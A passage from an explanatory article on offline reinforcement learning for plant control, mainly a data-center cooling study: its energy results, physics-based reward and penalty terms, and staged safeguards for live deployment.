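With $\kappa = 5$, the value used in benchmark tests, a score one unit below the threshold cuts the reward to a sixth. The policy may still move outside the logged data, but only for a large predicted gain.

The system ran at four power stations, where it displayed recommended settings and human operators decided whether to apply them. In reported tests of one to two hours at two stations, efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. This is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because the highest reading in a test will usually exceed the first one even if nothing has improved. In one test the exhaust gas also cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, another sign of better combustion. The cooling makes chance a less likely explanation, but the operators may also have paid closer attention during the test.

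### A data center under direct control

The best evidence comes from a policy that operated equipment directly. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. Each room has ten or eleven units that blow air over chilled-water pipes, and a controller sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. The baseline was the standard PID controller, which adjusts a unit according to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

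The logs covered 20 months in Room A and 15 in Room B, with a reading every five minutes. Conventional controllers produced all the data, so its coverage was narrow. In one two-day recording of PID control, several fans ran at an almost constant speed for long periods. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Control | Test period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
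|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Two days in May, about 7 hours each | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy on 4 units | The next three days, about 7 hours each | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy on 6 units | Six days in September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy on all units | 24 hours (A) and 55 hours (B) in autumn | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues describe this as a saving of 14% to 21% in the cooling system, but the percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers and pumps that supply them. The largest savings equal about 1% of the servers' electricity. The team compared autumn results with two days in May, though at similar server loads. A longer test in Room B supports the finding. The policy ran four units for 14 days, PID ran them for the next 14, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load.

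The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the limit of 25°C. For much of that time, PID still controlled most of the units in the room and could probably have compensated for some of the policy's mistakes. Also, 2,000 hours is only about 83 days, which may be too short to include rare events such as a failed pump.

### Physics and limits in place of missing data

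Some of what the log lacked came from known physics. A fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower saves 27%. Zhan and colleagues wrote this into the reward, and the policy did not have to learn it from examples. They also included a penalty for every temperature sensor in the cold aisles,

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\big)$$

before weighting, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees. It is 0.31 one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above. The policy could therefore learn that overheating is bad without a record of overheated servers, if its model could predict the temperatures.

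For that model, engineers specified which sensors are near each other and which cooling units affect them. The model also has to be consistent in time. One part predicts how the room changes over the next step, another predicts the change in reverse, and training penalizes any disagreement $\ell$ between them. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

$$E\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

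where $Q$ is the predicted long-term reward, $a$ is now the logged action and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term is behavior cloning, which keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did. The third discourages actions for which the two predictions disagree. In six-hour runs on a small test system, the policy saved much less energy without the consistency requirement.

Zhan and colleagues call this requirement time-reversal symmetry and describe it as fundamental physics. It seems closer to a check on the model, since warm and cold air mix irreversibly. This check could not distinguish the two reactors, because a model of either one can run consistently in both directions. The server rooms' logs must therefore have contained some information about the effects of the fans and valves, probably from the PID controllers' memory of past errors and from occasional abrupt adjustments.

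Several safeguards did not depend on the learned model being right:

- The team tested and inspected policies offline before connecting them to the equipment.
- The data center's operator allowed control of four units at first, then six, and then the whole room.
- The system averaged each command with the previous four, so settings could not jump.
- The team tried riskier methods only on the test system, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit.

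The last precaution proved worthwhile. CQL, a standard algorithm that is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, still let the air on the test system exceed its temperature limit.

Work from 2026 relies even more on physics. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) models data from the Frontier supercomputer and restricts some effects to the direction that physics allows. Such a restriction would prevent the mistaken conclusion that a heater cools a reactor. The study considers only small changes to flows and water temperature, and checks that the resulting states stay within the range of the training data. However, its savings are calculated from past records, and the method has not controlled the machine. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) combines a physics-based model with practical limits on the controls, and argues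 for conventional optimization as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

Evidence from real plants remains scarce. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that this evidence has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. One method it reviews first imitates the existing controller, then corrects each unsafe action before execution. This reduced temperature violations far more than penalties in the reward did, and still saved a substantial amount of power.
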